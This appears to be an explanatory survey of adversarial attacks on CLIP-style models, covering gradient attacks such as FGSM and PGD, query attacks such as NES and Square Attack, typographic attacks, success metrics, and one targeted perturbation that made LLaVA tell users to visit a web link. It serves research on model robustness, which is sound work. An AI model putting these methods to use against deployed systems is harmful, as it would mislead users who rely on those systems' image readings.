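# White-box and black-box attacks on CLIP-style models: invisible perturbations and written words

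## How CLIP labels an image and how attacks on it are classified

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder does the same for a short piece of text. OpenAI trained the two together so that a picture and a caption that describes it get similar lists. A user can then label a picture without further training by writing candidate descriptions and having CLIP pick the one whose list is closest to the picture's. Other groups have since built models with the same basic design, including OpenCLIP and SigLIP. Many multimodal language models (chatbots that accept images as well as text) also use an image encoder of this type to process pictures.

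Attackers can make all of these CLIP-style models mislabel images. They can change the pixels by amounts too small for most people to notice, or write a misleading word in the picture. For example, CLIP labelled an apple "iPod" because of a handwritten note stuck to it. Both methods exploit the same labelling rule.

### The labelling rule

Each encoder outputs a list of numbers called an embedding, which has between 512 and 1,024 entries in OpenAI's models. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. At each training step, the encoders process a batch of pairs, and the training procedure compares every image in the batch with every caption. It then adjusts both encoders to make the embeddings of each true pair more similar and those of mismatched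 pairs less similar, which is why the training is called "contrastive". SigLIP's training instead classifies each image-caption pair as a match or a mismatch independently of the other pairs in the batch, but users label images with it in much the same way.

Similarity means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on the embeddings' lengths, so programs usually scale every embedding to length 1 first. Every image and every text then becomes a point on the same high-dimensional sphere. *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) describes both CLIP and SigLIP this way.

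To label an image, the user puts each candidate label into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." and runs the results through the text encoder. CLIP's answer is the label whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image's embedding. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because the model has had no training on that particular set of labels. A further formula turns the similarities into probabilities. With $f_x$ for the embedding of image $x$ and $t_i$ for the embedding of label $i$, the probability of label $i$ is

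$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\cos(f_x, t_i)/T)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(f_x, t_j)/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025), a paper on defending CLIP, gives its usual value as 0.01, so dividing by $T$ means multiplying by 100. Radford and colleagues learned the temperature during training, starting from 0.07, and capped the multiplier at 100, so the usual temperature corresponds to their cap.

Suppose the only two candidate labels for a photograph of an apple are "apple", with a similarity of 0.25, and "iPod", with 0.22. The model multiplies these by 100 to get 25 and 22. The exponential of their difference, $e^3$, is about 20, so "apple" is twenty times as probable as "iPod", or roughly 95% against 5%. This large difference in probability comes from a gap of 0.03 in similarity, on a scale from −1 to 1. Any change to the image that shifts the two similarities towards each other by a total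 of just over 0.03 will flip the label. For example, it could lower "apple" to 0.234 and raise "iPod" to 0.236. The temperature doesn't affect which label scores higher. With $T = 1$, the probabilities would be about 51% and 49%, but the photograph would be equally easy to attack, so a high reported probability is poor evidence that a label is secure.

A similarity of 0.25 is normal for a correct answer. *Mind the Gap* (2022) showed that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy two completely separate regions of the space, even though training pulls matching pairs together, so even a good caption lies some distance from its picture. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) measured this for ImageBind, a model that extends CLIP's embedding space to sound and other inputs. Photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, had an average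 similarity of about 0.29 with their own labels and about 0.09 with randomly chosen ones. The rule therefore separates right labels from wrong ones within a band about 0.2 wide. An attacker's image can lie outside that band, because the rule doesn't penalise an image for being too close to a text. Zhang and colleagues made images that lie much closer to a text than any unaltered photograph does.

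### What the attacker knows

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it but may be able to send the model inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between. By this definition, almost every "white-box" attack on OpenAI's CLIP would be gray-box, because OpenAI published the model's weights but not its 400 million training pairs. People who work on CLIP use "white-box" more loosely, typically as Su and Balogh do, for an attacker who has the model, its gradients and the image's correct label. The weights matter in practice because they let the attacker calculate how each pixel affects each similarity and then alter the image in small steps along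 the gradient.

NIST describes full knowledge as a very strong assumption, useful mainly for testing a system against the worst case. The assumption is weaker for CLIP-style models because anyone can download the weights of OpenAI's CLIP or of OpenCLIP. If a company builds a product on one of these models without modifying it, anyone who guesses which model it uses has white-box access to the product's image encoder.

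Attackers without the weights differ in how much access they have to the target. Some services, such as Amazon's Titan, a commercial embedding model that Zhang and colleagues attacked, return embeddings or similarity scores. With scores, an attacker can alter the apple photograph slightly, see "iPod" go from 0.220 to 0.221, and keep the change. Other services return only the top label, so the attacker sees "apple" until the label changes to "iPod" and cannot tell whether earlier alterations helped. An attacker who cannot query the target at all can still compute a perturbation on a surrogate, a different model whose weights are public, and hope that it also works on the target. This is a transfer attack, and it counts as black-box however much the attacker knows about the surrogate. Zhang and colleagues also used a hybrid attack, which starts from a perturbation computed on surrogates and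 improves it by querying the target.

### What a viewer sees

The other way to classify an attack is by whether it changes the picture's pixels within a small limit or adds a word that anyone can read. This distinction is independent of the attacker's knowledge, as the table shows.

| What the attacker has | Small pixel change | Legible word |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the target | Gradient attack | Typographic attack, with wording or position tuned on the model |
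| Similarity scores or embeddings | Query attack that follows the scores | Typographic attack, keeping whichever word scores best |
| Top label only | Query attack that follows changes of label | Typographic attack, repeated until the label changes |
| No access to the target | Transfer attack from a surrogate | Typographic attack, made once and untested |

"White-box" describes how someone made an attack image, which a viewer cannot tell by looking at it. People may associate white-box attacks with invisible changes and black-box attacks with written words because the simplest way to make a tiny perturbation uses the model's weights, while the note on the apple needed no access to the model. But black-box attacks can also use small pixel changes. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, computed such changes on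 a set of CLIP-style surrogates and used them on commercial multimodal language models whose weights they did not have. With GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, they reached the intended picture content in 60% of cases. An attacker with full access can also use written words. Fort, in *Pixels still beat text*, had full access to CLIP in March 2021 and attacked the same small photographs with both handwritten class names and gradient-based pixel changes. The handwritten stickers worked without using the weights, and Fort's access to the weights did not make them any less visible.

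Fort doubted that the stickers should count as adversarial attacks in the traditional sense. Whether they do depends on how similarity to the original image is judged. NIST defines an adversarial example as a modified input that resembles the original, for instance by some measure of distance, but changes the model's prediction. A piece of paper reading "B I R D" fails this test by pixel distance because it completely replaces the pixels under it. But a person still plainly sees a dog with a sticker on it, which the model mislabels. NIST also describes these attacks as only "often" imperceptible, which leaves room for visible ones like the stickers.

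Researchers limit pixel changes with a perturbation budget, ε. If δ is the set of changes the attacker adds to the image, the usual condition is $\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon$, which means that no single value may change by more than ε. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so papers give ε in 255ths of the full range. With ε = 8/255, a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, a change of at most about 3% of the full range. The attacker may change every value at once, and an image at CLIP's usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values (three per pixel). Su and Balogh mostly use 4/255. Zhang and colleagues treat 16/255 as standard and test budgets from 1/255 to 32/255.

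Authors commonly call perturbations in this range "invisible" or "imperceptible", but the terms are a convention for small budgets, not a measurement of what people can see. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, notes that the budget alone does not measure how far an image has been distorted. Its attacked images had an average structural similarity to the originals of 0.85 at 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255, where 1 means identical, and the paper does not call any of the three "imperceptible". *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) used a learned measure of perceptual difference and found that its 8/255 perturbations changed the images about as much as cropping two pixels and resizing, and around ten times as much as saving a near-lossless JPEG. The perturbations are visible on close inspection in a minority of the images.

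Studies differ considerably on how often people notice attacked images. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people clean and attacked bird photographs, with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Viewers mostly missed the smallest changes but spotted the majority at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. In a similar test by Zhao and colleagues, using their own attack, participants identified only 27.4% of the attacked images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. Part of the difference is probably because Redgrave and Czajka first showed people a clean image next to an 8/255 one, and then showed them the same photographs at several strengths.

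Visibility also depends on the kind of attack. In a second test, Zhao and colleagues compared four attacks at the same 16/255 budget, and participants picked out 84% of the images from the most conspicuous attack and 30% from the least. These figures are useful only for ranking the attacks, because all 40 images had been attacked and each participant had to choose exactly 20, so the average had to be 50%. Overall, it seems safe to call 1/255 invisible to most people, while at 16/255 a fair share of viewers who are looking for a perturbation will find it. All of these participants knew to look for one, so somebody scrolling past the picture would presumably notice less.

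### Counting successes

A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong answer. *Attacks on multimodal models* (2024) writes the condition as $f_\theta(x) = C_t \neq C_i$, where $f_\theta$ is the model, $x$ is the attacked image, $C_t$ is the attacker's label and $C_i$ is the original label. An untargeted attack is easier because any wrong answer counts as success. If the apple example had a third candidate, "pear", with a similarity of 0.24, an untargeted attack would need a relative shift of just over 0.01 to make "pear" the top label. An attack targeting "iPod" would still have to make up 0.03 on "apple" and would also have to overtake "pear". With only two candidate labels, targeted and untargeted attacks have the same goal, so the length of the label list affects how impressive an untargeted result is.

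The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attacker reaches the goal. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still labels correctly under a stated attack. The two often don't add up to 100%, because models also make mistakes without any attack. In an invented test, a model labels 70 of 100 images correctly. After an untargeted attack it labels 42 correctly, and the 30 images it first got wrong are still wrong. Robust accuracy is 42%. The attack changed 28 right answers into wrong ones, so its success rate is 40% if one counts only the 70 images the model originally labeled correctly, or 28% if one counts all 100. A less careful author could report 58% by counting every wrong label after the attack, including the 30 errors the model had made without it.

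The choice matters less when an attack almost always succeeds. Su and Balogh tested an undefended CLIP model on 13 image collections, and a white-box attack with a budget of 4/255 cut its average accuracy from 62.57% to 0.11%. The success rate is 99.9% if all wrong labels count, and about 99.8% if only the images that were labeled correctly beforehand are included. For weaker attacks the gap can be as wide as in the invented test. Targeted attacks usually have a milder version of the problem, since some images may already get the target label before the attack. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this happened with at most 1% of the ImageNet photographs but with 32% of the thermal images, which had only two possible labels, "person" and "street".

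Multimodal language models answer in sentences, so researchers also have to decide what counts as reaching the target. Zhao and colleagues tested their attack on GPT-6 Astra with 1,000 pairs of source and target images and scored it in several ways. Their main success rate was 53%. Under three increasingly strict keyword tests, the same attack succeeded 62%, 47% and 18% of the time.

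## Attacks that use the model's gradients

An attacker who has CLIP's weights can treat it as an ordinary image classifier. The candidate labels stay the same while the attacker changes the image, so the text encoder only has to run once to turn each label into a fixed list of numbers. The pixels then affect the similarities between the image and the labels only through the image encoder, which the attacker can differentiate. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) defines attacks on zero-shot CLIP this way and notes that standard attacks on image classifiers will then find adversarial images.

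Most gradient-based attacks are older than CLIP and follow the same routine. The attacker picks a loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse, and calculates how each pixel value affects it. The attacker then changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, brings any change that exceeds the perturbation budget back within it, and repeats.

### A single step

The usual loss is the cross-entropy, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label $y$. Writing $s_i$ for the image's similarity to label $i$, the gradient of this loss with respect to the pixels works out as

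$$\nabla_x L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j \neq y} p_j\,(\nabla_x s_j - \nabla_x s_y)$$

Each wrong label adds to the gradient a direction that raises that label's similarity and lowers the correct label's, weighted by the wrong label's current probability. The earlier photograph of an apple has similarities of 0.25 for "apple", 0.24 for "pear" and 0.22 for "iPod". At the usual temperature, "pear" has a probability of about 26% and "iPod" about 3.5%, so an untargeted attack starts by pushing the picture mainly towards "pear", the nearest wrong label.

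The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2015, takes one step and uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

The attack raises a pixel value by the full budget ε if raising it would increase the loss, and lowers it by ε if raising it would reduce the loss. The size of the gradient entry doesn't matter, because the budget limits each value separately. Changing a pixel that has little effect doesn't reduce how much the attack can change the others.

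Close to the original picture, the similarities respond almost linearly to the pixels, so the effects of separate changes add up. Suppose that "apple" and "iPod" are the only labels, and let $g_i$ be the rate at which the "iPod" similarity minus the "apple" similarity increases as pixel value $i$ rises. Changes $\delta_i$ shift this difference by about $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$. If each $\delta_i$ is at most ε in size, the largest value of this sum is $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, which the FGSM step achieves.

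With some invented but convenient numbers, let the average size of $g_i$ be 0.0001, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving a single value by 1/255 then shifts the gap by 0.0000004, which is nothing. But the picture has 150,528 values, and moving all of them in their best directions gives

$$150{,}528 \times \frac{1}{255} \times 0.0001 \approx 0.059$$

"Apple" was only 0.03 ahead, so the label flips with room to spare. Moving about half of the values by 1/255 would be enough.

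Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect because the individual changes mostly cancel out. If every $g_i$ has the same size and each value moves up or down by 1/255 at random, the typical shift in the gap grows with the square root of the number of values and comes to about 0.00015, nearly 400 times smaller than the shift from the attack. Even noise of 16/255 would typically shift the gap by only 0.0024. *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* (Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley, 2023) reports this comparison on real CLIP models with photographs of pets. Random noise at 16/255 had very little effect on accuracy compared with the paper's gradient-based attack.

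### Repeating the step

The linear approximation gets worse as the picture moves away from its starting point. After one large step, the gradient may point in a different direction, and some of the changes that FGSM made may no longer help. Iterated attacks take smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \gamma\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y))\right)$$

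Here γ is the step size, and $\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}$ is the clipping operation, which moves any value that is more than ε from the original, or outside the range that an image can have, to the nearest allowed value. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio's basic iterative method (BIM) starts from the unaltered image. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the version that Madry and colleagues made standard, often starts from a random point within the budget. Papers on CLIP now mostly call both methods PGD.

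Su and Balogh use ten steps of 1/255 with a budget of 4/255 and a random start. If we ignore the random start, a pixel value of 120 could rise to 124 in the first four steps and then stay there, because clipping undoes any further increase. If the gradient changed sign at the seventh step, the value would drop to 123. Ten steps are enough for any value to cross its whole allowed range of eight units, so it can reach either end from any random start. The attack needs ten forward and backward passes through the image encoder.

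Several well-known attacks are variations on this procedure:

- The momentum iterative method (MIM), by Dong and colleagues, steps along a running total of the past gradients instead of the latest gradient alone, which makes the result more likely to work on other models too.
- DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, has no fixed budget and searches for a change just large enough to cross into another label, which in the apple example would be about half of 1/255 per value.
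- AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, runs several attacks, including two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes and a query attack that needs no gradients, and counts a picture as robust only if all of them fail.

### Aiming for one label, or for none

For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the correct label in the loss with the wanted label and goes down the gradient instead of up:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} - \gamma\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y_{\text{target}}))\right)$$

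With "iPod" as the target, the attack raises the score for "iPod" relative to both other labels, instead of moving the image towards "pear". Su and Balogh compared the untargeted and targeted attacks on six image collections at 4/255. CLIP's accuracy fell to 0.03% under the untargeted attack and 0.21% under the targeted one. These figures measure how often CLIP still gave the correct label, not how often it gave the attacker's chosen label, which is a harder test for the attack.

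The cross-entropy loss needs the whole list of candidate labels, because each of them affects the probabilities. An attacker can avoid this by using the target text alone and maximising the picture's similarity to it. Inkawhich and colleagues did so starting from random noise, and added a term that pushes the embedding away from where it started:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \cos(f_{x+\delta}, t_{\text{target}}) - \lambda \cos(f_{x+\delta}, f_x)$$

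The attack used a λ of 0.25 and ran for 500 steps on two CLIP models at once. In a test on one of those models, every image got the chosen label. A person would see only structured noise in the images, so the result is weak evidence about small changes to photographs. It does show that the attacker needs to know the name of only one label.

Dropping the first term leaves an attack that uses no labels at all. Inkawhich and colleagues call it "Away From Start":

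$$\min_{\delta}\; \cos(f_{x+\delta}, f_x)$$

Schlarmann and colleagues use a similar attack that maximises the squared distance between the two embeddings. Both attacks need a random start. The unaltered picture has a similarity of exactly 1 with itself, the maximum, so the gradient there is zero and the first step would not change the picture.

An attack without labels is less efficient because it can't avoid moving the image's embedding in directions that don't help one label overtake another. The gap between two labels' scores changes only as far as the image's embedding moves along the line between the two text embeddings. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) writes this change as $(t_i - t_j)^{\top}\Delta f$, where $\Delta f$ is the embedding's movement.

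Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, compared the two attacks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The unaltered pictures had an average similarity of 0.285 with their correct labels. The attack that used labels cut this to 0.120 and the attack without labels cut it to 0.170, although the attack without labels changed the pictures' embeddings much more. After that attack, the pictures had an average similarity of 0.271 to their originals, compared with 0.597 after the attack that used labels. The label-based attack's drop of 0.165 is more than five times the gap in the apple example. It brings similarity with the correct label most of the way down to the 0.09 that Zhang and colleagues found for randomly chosen labels, though they measured that on ImageBind.

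In Su and Balogh's comparison, an attack that only pushed the embedding away left an average accuracy of 10.04%, far more than the versions that used labels. How much accuracy remained seems to depend on the label list. On STL-10 and CIFAR-10, which have ten broad labels each, CLIP kept between a fifth and a quarter of its correct answers. On the three collections with about 100 labels each, it kept between 3% and 10%. One would expect this if the attack often moves a picture's embedding to something related. When Inkawhich and colleagues used a program that generates descriptions from embeddings, it described an attacked picture of a hamburger as a sandwich. With only "food" and "vehicle" as labels, the model would still classify that picture correctly, but with a list of 100 dishes it probably wouldn't.

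With a larger budget, the disadvantage mostly disappears. At 16/255, with 20 steps and momentum, "Away From Start" cut the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/32 to 1.7% on pet breeds and 0.0% on 101 kinds of food. ViT-B/32 is a small version of OpenAI's CLIP whose image encoder divides a picture into 32-by-32-pixel squares. The accuracy of a larger version, ViT-L/14, fell to 7.0% on pet breeds and 0.2% on food.

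### How much accuracy survives

Papers on defending CLIP usually also report results for the undefended model, and these results are the best recent record of what white-box attacks can do. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) averaged over 12 image datasets and attacked only the pictures that CLIP had labelled correctly, so the attack caused all of the lost accuracy. Cui and colleagues averaged over 16 datasets and used the two PGD versions from AutoAttack, counting a picture as robust only if both attacks failed. All the results in the table are for CLIP ViT-B/32.

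| Budget | Image collections | Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 12 | PGD, 10 steps | 66.52% | 3.40% | Malik and colleagues |
| 2/255 | 16 | Two AutoAttack versions of PGD, 20 steps each | 65.60% | 0.35% | Cui and colleagues |
| 2/255 | ImageNet only | Same | 61.89% | 0.27% | Cui and colleagues |
| 4/255 | 13 | PGD, 10 steps | 62.57% | 0.11% | Su and Balogh |
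| 4/255 | 12 | PGD, 10 steps | 66.52% | 0.07% | Malik and colleagues |

At 1/255, the attack changed about 95% of the correct answers. At 4/255, almost no correct answers were left, and Su and Balogh recorded an accuracy of 0.00% on seven of their 13 collections. Larger budgets add very little, and Malik and colleagues reported an accuracy of 0.02% at 16/255. The result was similar at 3/255, where Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, ran 40 steps of PGD on 5,000 ImageNet pictures and turned 3,066 right answers into wrong ones. That is 61% of the pictures, about the share of ImageNet that CLIP labels correctly without an attack.

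Other CLIP-style models are about as fragile. Cui and colleagues also tested image-to-text retrieval, in which a model picks the right caption for a photograph from many. On Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, a PGD attack at 2/255 cut the share of photographs for which CLIP ViT-B/16 ranked a correct caption first from 82.6% to 0.3%. The share fell from 88.3% to 1.0% for SigLIP and from 89.1% to 6.9% for CoCa, another model that matches images with text. CoCa did slightly better, but it had a larger encoder than the other two, and the three models also differ in training data and training method, so the test can't show which of these differences helped it.

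The 3.40% at 1/255 probably overstates CLIP's robustness. Robust accuracy under any one attack is only an upper limit, because a better attack with the same budget may succeed on the images that survived. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need*, tested undefended CLIP ViT-B/32 at 1/255 with several attacks on the same 16 datasets. Its average accuracy was 4.90% after 100 steps of PGD and 0.09% after AutoAttack. On STL-10, accuracy was 26.11% after PGD and 0.03% after AutoAttack.

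100 steps is plenty, so the number of steps can't be the explanation. One likely cause is the step size. Yu and colleagues used steps of 1/255, the same as the whole budget, so each step moved a pixel value either to the edge of its allowed range or halfway across it, and the attack couldn't make fine adjustments. The loss may also have contributed. In the gradient formula above, every term is multiplied by the probability of a wrong label. When CLIP is nearly certain of the right answer, these probabilities are close to zero, and rounding can reduce the whole gradient to zero. CLIP gets about 97% of STL-10 right, so it is presumably very confident about many of those pictures. AutoAttack adjusts its step size during the attack, and one of its PGD versions uses a loss based on ratios of score differences, whose gradient doesn't shrink in this way.

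Weak attacks can also distort comparisons between models. Yu and colleagues' adversarially trained CLIP model beat its closest rival by 9.58 percentage points under PGD but by only 0.08 points under AutoAttack, although they also changed one of its training settings between the two tests.

These results suggest that the true robust accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/32 is close to zero even at 1/255, a change that most viewers in Redgrave and Czajka's study did not notice. An attacker with the weights can make the perturbation invisible with almost no loss of success.

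### When an attacker has the weights

When a model's weights are public, an attacker can get full access by correctly guessing which model a product uses. Inkawhich and colleagues argue that only a few organisations train models at this scale, because it is so expensive, and that everyone else downloads them from the same few websites. In June 2023, they looked up the ten most downloaded models for zero-shot image classification on Hugging Face, the largest of these sites. Nearly all ten came from OpenAI or from LAION, the group behind many of the OpenCLIP models. A few were far more popular than the rest, and OpenAI's ViT-L/14 came first. An attacker who knows only that a product uses "some CLIP model" can therefore make a good guess at which one, and can hedge by computing a perturbation that works on several candidates at once. The download figures are more than three years old, so the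 most popular models have probably changed, but the argument still holds if a few models are much more popular than the rest.

It also requires that the product's developers left the weights unchanged, which is still common. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes CLIP as widely used frozen, meaning without further training, for zero-shot classification, and notes that developers also apply it to tasks such as image search and object detection. Multimodal language models often use a frozen CLIP encoder too. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that two openly available ones, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, both use the original ViT-L/14 image encoder unchanged. With access to the whole of LLaVA, they cut its average score for captioning photographs from 115.5 to 4.0 at a budget of 2/255. In a targeted example at 4/255, LLaVA described the original photograph as a busy city street, but told the user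 to visit a web link when shown the attacked copy. If the language model were secret and only the image encoder public, an attacker could still compute gradients for the encoder and push the picture's embedding away from its original position or towards a chosen text.

An attacker who has the weights can find the correct label by looking at the picture, but may not know the product's list of labels. Without that list, the attacker can't use the most efficient loss, but can still aim for one guessed label or use an attack that needs no labels. The product may also resize or crop the picture before the encoder processes it. An attacker who knows these operations can include them in the gradient calculation. Otherwise, the operations may weaken the perturbation, because small adversarial changes are often sensitive to flips, rotations and changes of colour.

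A developer can also add a defence without telling anyone. Malik and colleagues assume an attacker who has the public model but doesn't know what defences the developer has added around it, which they consider realistic for products built on open models. This attacker has white-box access to CLIP but not to the complete system. If the developer has instead trained the weights further, or the attacker has guessed the wrong model, the attacker is using gradients from a different network than the one in the product, and the attack becomes a transfer attack.

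## Attacks that can only query the model

An attacker without the weights can't calculate a gradient, but can send altered copies of a picture to the model and compare the answers. The attack usually takes fewer queries if the service returns embeddings or scores than if it returns only the top label.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

The most direct way to estimate a gradient is to change one pixel value, see how the score moves, and repeat this for every other value. At CLIP's usual input size, that would take more than 150,000 queries for each step of the attack. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used a much cheaper method called natural evolution strategies (NES). It changes all the values at once by random amounts and sends the altered copies in pairs:

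$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[F(x+\sigma u_i)-F(x-\sigma u_i)\right]u_i$$

$F$ is the score the attacker wants to raise, such as the apple photograph's similarity to "iPod" minus its similarity to "apple". Each $u_i$ is a pattern of random noise with one normally distributed number per pixel value, σ sets the strength of the noise, and $n$ is the number of query pairs. In each pair, the attacker adds the pattern to the picture for one query and subtracts it for the other. The pattern gets a positive weight in the estimate if adding it gives the higher score, and a negative weight otherwise. The picture's original score contributes equally to both results and cancels out, which makes the estimate less noisy. The attacker then runs PGD with $\hat{g}$ in place of the true gradient.

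Each pair costs two queries. With 50 pairs per step, an attack of 100 steps takes 10,000 queries.

In the earlier invented example, where every pixel value had an equally large effect, an estimate from 50 pairs would get the sign right for only about 50.7% of the values. But that small advantage adds up over 150,528 values. A step of 1/255 would narrow the gap between "apple" and "iPod" by about 0.0009, compared with 0.059 for a step along the true gradient. The attacker would therefore need about 35 steps, or 3,500 queries, to close the whole gap of 0.03.

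Ilyas and colleagues tested NES on Inception v3, an ordinary ImageNet classifier, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 13/255). The attack reached a randomly chosen target label for 99.2% of pictures, with a median of 11,550 queries. When the model returned only the top label and its probability, the success rate was 93.6% and the median rose to 49,624 queries. In that setting, the attacker can see the target's score only when the target is the top label, so the attack has to start from a picture that already gets that label and gradually bring it closer to the original.

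Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) is almost the same method as NES. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) drew each entry of the noise as either +1 or −1 instead of from a normal distribution. SPSA divides the score difference by each entry of the noise, while NES multiplies by it. Dividing by +1 or −1 gives the same result as multiplying, but dividing by normally distributed noise would produce huge values wherever an entry was close to zero. Uesato and colleagues also tried NES and thought the choice between such methods mattered little. They used SPSA mainly to test defences that make a model's gradients useless without making the model robust. Against one such defence for ImageNet classifiers, SPSA cut accuracy from 75% in the original evaluation to 0% at 2/255. RoZ, a benchmark covered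 later, includes results for both methods on CLIP-style models.

Both methods need a score that responds to small changes, so a service could hinder them by rounding its scores coarsely. If the service returns embeddings of both pictures and texts, the attacker can calculate the similarities exactly and choose any target text, whatever labels the final product uses.

### Random search over squares

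An attacker who has scores can also try changes without estimating the gradient and keep those that help. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known method of this kind and the query attack included in AutoAttack. It starts by covering the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers each colour by the full budget ε. It then picks a square at a random position, sets the change inside it to +ε or −ε for each colour, and queries the model. If the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring wrong label has shrunk, the attack keeps the square. Otherwise it discards the square and tries another.

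The squares get smaller as the attack goes on. With a limit of 10,000 queries and a picture 224 pixels wide, the first squares are about 50 pixels across and the last about three. The attack keeps nearly every pixel value at one end of its allowed range, where successful perturbations usually lie.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on three ImageNet classifiers at the same budget of 0.05. The attack failed on at most 0.3% of the pictures. The average number of queries ranged from 31 to 197, and on one of the classifiers the median was 1, so the opening stripes were enough for at least half the pictures. These counts are far below those for NES, probably mostly because Ilyas and colleagues had to reach a random target label. The three classifiers were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture, and the paper's argument for using squares depends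 on how such filters work. Most CLIP-style models now use vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches, so the counts may not be as low for them.

### Adversarial illusions, from full access to queries alone

Zhang and colleagues used the Square Attack in one of the few studies that compare white-box, transfer and query attacks on CLIP-style embeddings. With the weights, they used PGD to bring a picture's embedding as close as possible to that of a chosen text:

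$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon}\; 1-\cos(f_{x+\delta},\, t_{\text{target}})$$

They took 100 ImageNet photographs, paired each with a random target label, and ran 7,500 steps. The attack counted as successful if zero-shot classification gave the photograph its target label. At 1/255, it succeeded on 93% of the photographs for ImageBind and 90% for AudioCLIP, which extends a convolutional version of CLIP to sound. At 4/255 and above, it succeeded on all of them. Thermal images were harder to attack. At 1/255 the rate was 39%, hardly above the 32% that got the target label without any attack, and it reached 100% only at 8/255.

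For the transfer attack, Zhang and colleagues averaged the same objective over two OpenCLIP models, one a transformer and the other convolutional. For the query attack, they had access only to the target's embeddings and used the Square Attack with a limit of 100,000 queries per picture. If the attacker also knows some labels that neither describe the picture nor are the target, the objective can include a term that pushes the picture away from them:

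$$\min_{\delta}\; -\cos(f_{x+\delta},\, t_{\text{target}}) + \log\sum_{j} e^{\cos(f_{x+\delta},\, t_j)}$$

The sum is over those other labels. The paper has a minus sign before the logarithm, presumably by mistake, since it would pull the picture towards the other labels and the paper's explanation describes the opposite. The hybrid attack starts the same search from the transfer attack's result.

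The table gives the results at 16/255.

| Setting | Target model | Average queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | ImageBind | None | 100% |
| White-box | AudioCLIP | None | 100% |
| Transfer from two OpenCLIP models | ImageBind | None | 100% |
| Transfer from two OpenCLIP models | AudioCLIP | None | 90% |
| Query | ImageBind | 18,942 | 98% |
| Query | AudioCLIP | 4,112 | 100% |
| Query | Amazon Titan | 20,919 | 30% |
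| Hybrid | Amazon Titan | 18,019 | 42% |

The two transfer results come from closely related models. ImageBind's image encoder started out as a CLIP encoder, and the AudioCLIP figure is for a partly trained version that was still close to CLIP. The perturbations did not work on the fully trained version.

Titan is the most realistic target, because Amazon has published neither its weights nor its design. The transferred pictures were a better starting point for the search than the originals, though only 3% of them worked on Titan directly. The hybrid attack's advantage is uncertain, because the Titan test used only 50 pictures and the difference between 30% and 42% is six pictures. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Titan may be partly based on CLIP, though the attack may also work on less closely related models.

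The query attack stopped as soon as the picture got the target label. At that point, the picture's similarity to the target was no higher than an ordinary photograph's similarity to its own label. This was enough for classification, but when a program generated new pictures from ImageBind's embeddings, almost none of them showed the target. When Zhang and colleagues let the search use all 100,000 queries, 38% of the generated pictures showed it.

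### A few pixels of any colour

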